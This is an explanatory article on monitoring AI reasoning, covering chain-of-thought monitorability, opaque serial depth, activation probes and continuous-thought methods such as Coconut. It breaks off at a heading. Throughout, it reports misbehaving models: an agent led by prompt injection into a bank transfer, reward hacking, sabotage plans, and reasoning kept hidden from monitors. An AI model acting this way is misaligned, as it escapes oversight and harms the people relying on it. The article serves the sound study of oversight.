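# Monitoring AI reasoning that takes place in images or latent tokens

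## How monitoring written reasoning works and what it depends on

Many current AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought (CoT), by having a person or, more often, a second AI model check it for signs of misbehaviour. CoT monitoring works only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text. Some models now do part of their reasoning in images, in vectors of numbers that pass from one step to the next, or in layers that run several times before the model produces a word. Someone reading the text sees little or none of this reasoning. How much oversight remains in these cases depends on why CoT monitoring works.

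Suppose an agent (a model that uses tools and acts on its own) with access to a bank account opens a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction to send money, and it makes the transfer. In the log of its actions, this looks like an ordinary payment. But its chain of thought may well contain the sentence "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives that sentence as an example of what models write when they fall for this kind of attack, called a prompt injection. The paper, by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, also cites "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from the reasoning of misbehaving models. A monitor that reads the sentence about the transfer in time can block the payment or hold it for a person to review.

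### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. For each token, it looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all leading models are transformers. At every position in the text, each transformer layer uses an attention step to bring in information from earlier positions, then transforms the result with a small network. A layer's output vector at one position is called an activation, or hidden state.

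At the top of the stack the model normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix U, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The product is a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software draws one token from this distribution. The whole process, from input to next token, is a forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the input, and the next pass starts again from the bottom layer.

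Within a forward pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A result that first appears at layer 40 can feed layers 41 and above, at its own position and at later ones, but it can reach layer 5 only through the sampled token. This route carries little information, since a choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64,000 bits.

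### How images enter a model and how some models produce them

A model that accepts pictures usually starts by cutting each picture into small square patches. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. An image encoder, a separate network usually trained on pictures beforehand, turns each patch into a vector that reflects the patch and its surroundings. These vectors differ from the language model's own vectors in length and in what their numbers mean, so a projection converts them. In the simplest case, the projection is a single matrix W and an offset b, which turn a patch vector v into Wv + b; other designs use a small network. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, sit in the sequence next to the word tokens, and the language model's layers process both in the same way.

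A language model needs extra components to produce images. One approach uses a codebook, a numbered list of several thousand vectors. An encoder replaces each region of a picture with the number of the closest codebook entry, and these numbers are added to the language model's vocabulary. The model can then sample image codes the same way it samples words, and a decoder converts the finished sequence of codes into a picture. Other models output continuous vectors and pass them to a separate image generator, commonly a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in small steps.

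A model that feeds its own image tokens back into the next pass can use them, as it uses words, to carry an intermediate result from its last layer back to its first. But a monitor that reads only text receives at best a string of code numbers, unless someone runs the decoder to produce the image. If the model's visual vectors never go to a decoder, there is no image to inspect.

### Why models reason where people can read it

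Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a chain of thought might work, and they put very different weight on them.

The first is necessity. Hard tasks require working memory because they take many steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A transformer can pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only through the sampled token, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. A model's opaque serial depth is how long a chain it can run without such a readable point. Korbak and colleagues also cite a supporting theoretical result that transformers allowed to write a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those that are not.

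This alone would show only that the text contains information the model uses, not that anyone can understand it, since a model could in principle give the tokens private meanings. But models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they tend to keep using words the way people do. Korbak and colleagues combine the two claims into what they call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand that chain of thought.

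Monitoring written reasoning depends on the model using its sequence as working memory and on people being able to read that sequence, and either condition can fail without the other. A model that reasons in image tokens may still depend on its sequence as working memory, but the sequence is no longer in natural language, so people may not be able to read it. Continuous thoughts, which are activations fed straight back in as the next input, let a model pass information from its later layers to its earlier ones without using words. A looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly, can complete more steps before it needs to write anything. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues named architectures of these last two kinds as a threat to monitoring because such models might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts.

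Even where the property holds, the text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations. It is also unclear whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them probably do, especially those that call for planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. But an agent that people routinely trust with high-stakes work might do serious damage in one easy step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise says that CoT monitoring protects best against harms that only complex reasoning makes possible.

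The second reason is propensity. Models often reason aloud on tasks they could do without it. This habit lets a monitor catch things it would otherwise miss, but the architecture doesn't enforce it. Korbak and colleagues list pressures that might override it, including a model's awareness that someone reads its reasoning and a training penalty on long chains of thought. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the monitoring success so far came from necessity rather than habit. In a later summary, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) makes the stronger claim that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. This is true of particular models at a particular time, and it can change without any change in architecture.

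Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the final answer or action and adjusts the model towards higher scores. As long as the developer leaves the chain of thought out of the scoring, the text only has to help the model reach a good result, not look good, so the model may write down an intention to cheat even though training rewards good behaviour. In the older practice of asking a chat model to "think step by step", the reasoning was part of the output and had to be as polite and harmless as the rest.

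The protection is incomplete. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people may also make the reasoning look more acceptable. Heavy reinforcement learning could instead push the reasoning away from legible English, because scoring only the outcome doesn't reward readability.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

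A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. It is monitorable for a given property if a reader can tell from it whether the model's behaviour has that property. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose a model's prompt includes the answer as a hint. The model uses the hint, then writes a page of algebra that had no bearing on its answer, and remarks halfway through that the result agrees with the hint. The page is a poor description of how the model reached its answer, but it is enough for a monitor that only checks whether the model used the hint. A chain of thought can also be faithful without being monitorable, for example if the model records every step accurately in a shorthand that no monitor can follow.

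One way researchers test faithfulness is to alter the chain of thought and check whether the final answer changes. If it rarely does, the text may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. Korbak and colleagues accept such tests as a rough proxy for monitorability, but note that they mostly use simple question answering and do not distinguish reasoning the model had to write out from reasoning it merely tended to write out. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, and it is often enough for safety. The Frontier Model Forum claims only that the text and the internal computation often correlate meaningfully in current leading models, not that the text mirrors the computation.

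Monitorability also depends on the reader. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, and treats it as depending on both the monitor and the agent. A more capable monitor may extract more from the same text, and some agents are harder for any monitor to read. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability more broadly as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other available evidence. Under this definition, a model with no readable reasoning can still be partly monitorable.

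### Reading the reasoning compared with watching the actions

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that companies, outside organisations and governments use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. Developers have to decide what information to give these monitors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that review the agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), its chain of thought, or both, and OpenAI adds activations. Hidden reasoning does not affect a monitor that reviews only actions, but such a monitor can miss cases like the bank transfer above, where the action looks normal and only the motive is wrong.

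OpenAI's suite, which it published in December 2025 alongside the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, measures the difference. It has 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them, and each evaluation follows one of three designs:

- Intervention evaluations make one controlled change to the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can find out why the behaviour changed. Ordinary monitoring tests ask only whether a behaviour occurred.
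- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, for instance a mathematics problem that yields only to certain theorems. Human experts list the routes in advance, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the experimenters can reliably check some property of the result, such as whether a program games its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the reasoning or the actions.

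The cases range from normal tasks without misbehaviour to flattery of the user, social bias, and cheating or lying. Monitors are scored by g-mean², which in its standard form multiplies how often the monitor flags cases that have the property by how often it leaves alone cases that don't. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it gets every case without the property wrong.

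OpenAI found that reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than watching only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. When monitors of the model o4-mini had more time to reason, their scores rose faster if they could see the chain of thought. Agents that thought for longer were also easier to monitor. However, monitorability was very low on at least one test, Scruples, which looks for reasoning about flattery.

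A smaller experiment in the same work shows how much it matters that the text is private. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new material. Monitoring improved, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. The models were less forthcoming in their replies to the user than in their reasoning.

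The suite also gives early evidence about hidden reasoning in ordinary text models. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can take place in activations. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This approach requires extra computation and sacrifices some capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The results are somewhat fragile because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties behind monitorability were weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*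 (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expected this weakening to continue as models grow more intelligent.

A better monitor cannot recover information that the written reasoning leaves out. OpenAI found that larger and more capable models generally make better monitors, but *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a limit to this. Its experiments trained models with rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. Some of the models kept writing out their work, and the monitor caught them. In others, the reasoning shrank to short, uninformative phrases while the cheating appeared in the output. Replacing a weak monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with the much newer gpt-5.6-luna raised two versions of the g-mean² score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

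### Looking at activations: the logit lens and the probe

The information may still be inside the network. Two simple tools for finding it there recur throughout research on hidden reasoning.

The logit lens turns an activation into words. An independent researcher who writes as nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020. A model normally applies the unembedding matrix U only to the hidden state of its last layer, but the hidden states of earlier layers have the same length, so nothing prevents anyone from applying U to them too. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online textbook, has the formula, which for layer l reads

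pₗ = softmax(U · LN(hₗ))

where hₗ is the hidden state and LN is the normalisation that the model applies before its output. The result is a list of the tokens that the model would favour if it had to stop at layer l. No training is involved, which makes the method cheap.

The logit lens can also mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to produce plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One reason is that a network may represent the same feature differently at different depths, while the unembedding matrix U fits only the last layer. The tuned lens therefore applies a small learned correction to each layer's output before decoding it. Both lenses decode into single vocabulary entries, so a thought that no token expresses appears as a poor approximation or as noise.

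A probe answers one question that the researcher has chosen beforehand, for instance whether the model is deceiving someone. The researcher collects activations from examples with known labels and trains a small classifier on them. In a linear probe the classifier is a weighted sum:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A probe does not need a written chain of thought, and it takes almost no compute to run. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. But a probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, whereas a person reading a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody had thought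 to look for. A successful probe also shows only that the activation contains the information, not that the model uses it.

Researchers usually grade probes and many other detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad cases a detector catches against the share of good cases it wrongly flags, at every possible alarm threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

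A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical, because misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million agent runs are bad. If, at the chosen threshold, a detector catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when the model can easily try again. But if every alarm goes to a human reviewer, the same detector may be too expensive to run.

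## How much a model can compute without writing anything down

The case for monitoring written reasoning is strongest when a task is too long for the model to do without writing down its steps. That limit depends on the architecture, because a forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers and each layer can extend a chain of dependent steps only a little. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, proposed ways to quantify the limit.

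### Why layers limit serial reasoning

Some long calculations need few steps in sequence. To add up 1,000 numbers, a computer can add them in 500 pairs at once, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Other calculations have no obvious shortcut. One example is squaring a hundred-digit number, keeping the middle hundred digits, and repeating this 1,000 times. Each round needs the previous result, so extra processors help little. A transformer does a lot of work in parallel within each layer, but the layers run one after another. If a round of squaring took two layers, a 60-layer model could complete 30 rounds in a forward pass.

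A model can get past this limit by writing. If it writes down its result after 30 rounds, it can do another 30 in the next pass, and so on for as long as it has room to write.

While a model generates text, the key-value cache stores vectors from every layer at every earlier position. This gives each layer more material to work with, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of steps the model can compute without writing anything down. Each layer can read only what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached that same layer. One attention step can carry information across thousands of positions, but it also moves that information up a layer, so in a 60-layer model the information reaches the top after 60 steps.

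### Opaque serial depth

Simply counting layers is a crude measure, since it is unclear what a layer is. A normalisation step could count as a layer of its own or as part of another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a measure from complexity theory instead. They describe a network as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and the network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit C that computes the same function f:

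Depth(f) = min over C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this limit, any network would count as shallow, because a shallow circuit could store a table of every possible input and its answer.

A neuron with four inputs, for example, has a depth of four gates. Multiplying the inputs by their weights adds one gate to the depth because all four multiplications happen at once. Adding the four products in pairs adds two more, and the activation function adds another. In general, summing n terms adds ⌈log₂ n⌉ to the depth, where the brackets mean rounding up.

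Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate opaque serial depth by marking every point in the computation that a person could read, including the input and output, and measuring the longest stretch between marked points. In a transformer that reasons in text, every sampled token is a marked point, so the longest stretch is one forward pass. The longest stretch can be very different in other designs. In this table, L is the number of layers, D the length of an activation, T the number of tokens and R the number of reasoning steps.

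| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, where each layer passes a state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous thoughts, if people cannot read them | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between sessions | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

Complexity theorists have shown that shallow circuits can simulate transformers with a fixed number of layers. They also widely believe that shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that ordinary algorithms solve in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions with uncertain outcomes. If the theorists are right, a model that answers in one pass must fail once such problems get large enough. But these results concern problems that grow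 without limit, so a developer cannot use them to work out the problem size at which a particular 60-layer model has to start writing down intermediate steps.

### What counts as a readable point

The calculated depth depends heavily on which points in the computation someone counts as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth of a Google DeepMind model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text. They got 23,571 if the information passed between revisions counts as readable, and 608,016 if it does not.

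Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is at that point. The other is to ask whether training pushed the content towards human language. Both require judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the training criterion into a firmer rule. They call their version NLS depth, for depth between "natural-language-rooted" points. Such a point has to meet these conditions:

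- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
- The model can output only tokens whose meaning comes from that training, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as one for the end of a text.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.
- Training does not send gradients back through the point. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this, but state it separately because it matters so much.

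Gradients measure how a small change to each number would affect the result. If they flow from one reasoning step back into the previous one, training can change what passes between the steps to whatever helps the later step, whether or not people can read it. Sampling a word normally blocks this flow, because a word can't change by a small amount.

Continuous thoughts fail these conditions, and so do invented tokens that a model learns to reason with. Without the third condition, a developer could translate a model's activations into long passages of text, translate the text back for the next step, and claim that the model reasons in English. If training optimised those passages to preserve the activations, the words might mean nothing like what they appear to mean.

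The two groups disagree about one borderline design, where the model feeds back a weighted mixture of several candidate words' vectors instead of choosing one word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the mixture readable because it still consists of words and the training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues consider it unreadable because such mixtures don't appear in pre-training and ordinary language has nothing like them. If a model reasons this way for 1,000 steps, whether the mixtures count as readable changes its calculated depth by a factor of 1,000.

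### A worked example

For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden size d (the length of an activation) and context length S, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Nearly everything in the brackets comes from sums. Each layer sums over d terms three times, and once each over the width of its feed-forward network, the width of an attention head and the length of the context. The formula assumes that the feed-forward network is four times as wide as d, which makes its term ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2, and that an attention head has 128 numbers, which adds 7. The remaining operations add 8, so the constants 2, 7 and 8 total 17.

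A hypothetical model has 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the model's depth, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160.

| How the model reasons | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| 1,000 written steps | Longest unread stretch is still one pass | 5,160 |
| Every layer runs twice before each token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
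| 1,000 chained latent steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

A model that writes 1,000 steps may do as much serial work as one that chains 1,000 latent steps, but the first gives a monitor something to read after every pass. Ordinary scaling adds little serial depth by comparison. Doubling the context adds 60, and doubling the hidden size adds 240.

The figure for the looped model assumes each repetition keeps its own cache. If repetitions share a cache, a late repetition at one token can feed an early repetition at the next. Sheffield and colleagues note that the depth then grows with the number of tokens.

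### Depths of open-weight models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depths of Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and released a program that does it automatically. The program takes seconds instead of hours, but it misses some simplifications, so its estimates are about 28% higher. Engels and colleagues used the program on Gemma 4.

| Model | By hand | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
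| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | – | 8,978 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | – | 10,886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | – | 21,235 |

All of these are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is intractable, and they can be loose. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. It looks much deeper than the larger 31B model mainly because the program counts the sorting of tokens between subnetworks as serial computation. Engels and colleagues point out that this sorting makes the model run faster but adds nothing to its real depth.

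Figures based on different definitions are not comparable either. Redwood Research calculated an NLS depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B (the approximate formula gives 1,976), less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same model. This figure is lower because NLS depth allows a gate to perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so a single gate can do the work of several operations. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

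No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by Redwood's measure, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has also grown slowly, and across open models it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Redwood expects depth to increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running every layer twice would double a model's depth immediately.

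### Why images are a harder case

Under Redwood's rules, a picture can be a readable point, just as a sentence can. If a model learned in pre-training to produce recognisable images and draws a diagram halfway through a problem, people can inspect that intermediate result. The model's NLS depth increases only by the depth needed to generate the image.

Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless call multimodal reasoning "somewhat more fraught". Words are discrete, so a developer who wants gradients to flow between reasoning steps has to replace them with something else, and the change is easy to spot. Image patches may be continuous vectors from the start, so training could send gradients through them without visibly changing the format. If the patches came to carry arbitrary information that no longer corresponded to what the picture looked like, Sheffield and colleagues would stop counting them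 as readable. Readability therefore depends on how the developer trained the model and what the image means in its reasoning, and an outsider cannot establish either by checking that the model outputs images.

When they wrote, they knew of no widely used model for which this was a pressing problem. Image generation usually came at the end, as part of the output, and as far as they knew, ChatGPT's image reasoning only cropped or otherwise transformed the user's pictures.

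### Where the measure falls short

Ordinary post-training does not affect a model's NLS depth, so reinforcement learning could turn the chain of thought into gibberish without changing the depth. A low depth is no evidence that the written reasoning is understandable or complete. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains a model, while it can still choose a different design. Redwood considered requiring the text to stay legible, but that would give companies a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which might make it less honest.

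The measure also gives odd values for some architectures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs two repetitive normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But each handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any hidden planning. Redwood calls the added depth a flaw in its definition. Kimi-K3 also has an unusually high depth per layer, because some of its attention layers carry a running state from token to token. In this case, Redwood thinks the depth does make the model somewhat harder to monitor, though probably less than the same depth from extra layers would.

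A more serious gap is that depth measures only the longest chain of computation. Agents that work in parallel and exchange activations instead of text could therefore do much more hidden work together with little increase in depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) gives the example of agents that share parts of their key-value caches, and asks companies to disclose how their agents communicate as well as how deep their models are. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable tokens.

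### How much of the depth models learn to use

A model's depth sets an upper limit on how much it can compute without writing anything down, but the model may fall far short of that limit. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) tested how many planning steps models could learn to carry out within a single forward pass.

The task is to find a route on a star-shaped graph, where several branches of equal length run outwards from a centre. The model is given a shuffled list of the links between randomly numbered points, along with the centre and the destination, which is at the end of one branch. It must name the first point on the route without writing any working. All branches look alike from the centre, so a model that cannot trace the route can only pick a branch at random, and with k branches it will be right 1/k of the time. The most efficient method is to work backwards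 from the destination. A longer branch requires more repetitions of the same step but no new idea.

Xu and colleagues trained each model on one branch length at a time and gave it feedback only on the final answer, so it could not learn short routes first and build up to longer ones. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

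A model passed at a given length if it beat chance, at a significance level of 10⁻⁵, for at least one of five branch counts ranging from 2 to 10.

| Model | Preparation | Most steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

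Larger models did much better with many branches but only slightly better with long ones. When Xu and colleagues instead taught models to write out the backward search, the models solved 20-step routes, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates.

The obstacle seems to be discovering the method rather than carrying it out. Models that had learned five-step routes could solve some routes of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance. Extra layers didn't help either, as the small transformer failed at four steps with 8, 16 and 32 layers. For this task, then, a model's calculated depth is a poor guide to how far it can plan without writing anything down.

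Xu and colleagues think the ceiling supports CoT monitoring, provided it also applies beyond planning. But the ceiling depends on training without any easier versions of the problem. They cite work by Saparov and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers learned at least 15 hidden steps from a mixture of short and long routes, and ordinary training data also mixes easy and hard problems. A model can also learn hidden planning from written planning. By gradually removing the written steps, Xu and colleagues got the small transformer to six steps on graphs with two branches, without changing its architecture or, therefore, its NLS depth.

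The exact limits for the larger models are also uncertain. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, compared with 10,000 for the smaller Qwen models. At five steps, GPT-4o solved graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four, while Qwen 3-32B succeeded only with four and five. Whether a model learned the method in a given training run seems to have depended more on luck than on a firm limit on planning. GPT-5.4 could not be fine-tuned, so the seven steps it managed are a lower bound on what it might achieve with training.

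## Reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words

Since late 2024, researchers have been training models to use continuous thoughts, which let a model do more reasoning than a single forward pass allows without generating text. How soon this threatens oversight depends partly on how well such models perform and partly on whether the vectors do the reasoning at all. Several teams have tested the second question by changing or deleting the vectors.

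### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known method, Coconut, whose name is short for "chain of continuous thought". A Coconut model answers a question as follows:

1. It reads the question, then a marker that switches it into latent mode.
2. It runs a forward pass and uses the last hidden state, instead of a sampled word, as the next input.
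3. It repeats this for a fixed number of passes, and each pass adds one vector to the sequence.
4. A second marker switches it back to language mode, and it writes the answer.

A hidden state can replace a word's vector as input because the two have the same length. But a pretrained model has never received such inputs, and there are no known correct vectors to train it on. Hao and colleagues therefore start with written reasoning and replace it with vectors in stages. For a problem with the written steps "3 × 4 = 12", "12 − 5 = 7" and "7 × 2 = 14", the model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other two. By the end, vectors have replaced all the steps, and the model writes only the answer.

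Training scores only the text that remains, so the first vectors can help the model predict that text without meaning "3 × 4 = 12". The method is also slow to train because the vectors must be computed one at a time, each with its own forward pass.

The original results are mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Hao and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on ProsQA, where the model has to find a path through linked statements such as "every lempus is a rorpus".

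| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Coconut used about 8 tokens and vectors per arithmetic problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning, but it got fewer answers right. On graph search, it used fewer tokens and vectors and was far more accurate than written reasoning. Pause tokens are fixed fillers that give the model extra positions to compute in but pass no result back to the bottom layer. They did almost as well as Coconut on graph search, so most of the gain there came from the staged training. The continuous thoughts added much only on arithmetic, where accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than with pause tokens.

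### How much one vector can carry

In GPT-2, a sampled token conveys at most 15.6 bits, while a hidden state takes up 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much. Yet Coconut shortened arithmetic reasoning only about threefold and lost accuracy. The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* makes the same comparison and warns that there are many reasons not to expect the theoretical ratio in practice.

The vector takes up 12,288 bits, but the next pass may get less information than that from it. Two vectors that differ only in the last decimal places will usually have the same effect, and the model can use other differences only if training has taught it to write and read them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found that a continuous thought's influence on the answer is often concentrated in a few directions of the vector.

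The comparison also understates how much information written reasoning can carry, because the 15.6-bit limit applies only to what returns to the bottom layer. The upper layers can still use the cache.

### Training the vectors on written reasoning

Coconut's vectors learn only indirectly from the text they replace. Two later methods give them more guidance.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, use distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. In CODI the same network plays both parts. As teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As student, it gets the same question, produces six continuous thoughts and then writes the answer. Both versions pass through the phrase "The answer is:", and training compares their activations at the colon, layer by layer:

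L = (1/M) Σₗ |hₗ(teacher) − hₗ(student)|

Here M is the number of layers. This term moves the student's activations toward the teacher's and leaves the teacher's unchanged. The idea is that a model that has read the reasoning already has the information it needs for the answer by the time it reaches the colon. Shen and colleagues leave out the last written step because it contains the answer, which the teacher could copy.

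On GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K against 44.1% for written reasoning, and ran about 2.7 times as fast. But CODI constrains only the state that the thoughts lead to, so each thought can contain anything that leads to that state.

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving Coconut more continuous thoughts improved its accuracy at first, but adding a fifth made accuracy collapse to 12.5%. The thought vectors had become nearly identical. When decoded into words, they still contained numbers but almost no operators such as plus and minus.

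SIM-CoT prevents this with a second network, the decoder, which is needed only during training. The decoder receives a single thought and must write the matching step, such as "12 − 5 = 7". Its errors are backpropagated into the thought, so each vector has to encode its own step. On GPT-2, this raised Coconut's score from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% that Wei and colleagues measured for written reasoning. The decoder can also translate the thoughts for a human reader. However, training requires only that the written step be recoverable from the vector, which can also hold other information.

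### Mixtures of words

A less drastic change keeps the vectors close to language. *Soft Thinking* (2025) describes a method in which the model feeds back a weighted average of word vectors:

s = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of word i and eᵢ its vector. If the model gives "add" 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input is 0.6 of the vector for "add" plus 0.4 of the vector for "multiply". No training is necessary. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) explains this by the fact that such averages always lie in the region between word vectors the model already knows.

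Researchers hoped that the model would pursue both options at once. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models mostly follow the likeliest word in the mixture and largely disregard the others. If so, printing the top word at every step would show a monitor most of what the model is using. This would support Brown-Cohen and colleagues in their disagreement with Redwood over whether mixtures are readable. But the models in the study had not been trained on mixtures. *SofT-GRPO* uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason with mixtures, and a model trained this way could learn to use the less likely words if they improve its results.

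### Abstract tokens and full-bandwidth transformers

Two designs from 2026 keep sampled tokens but put them to new uses.

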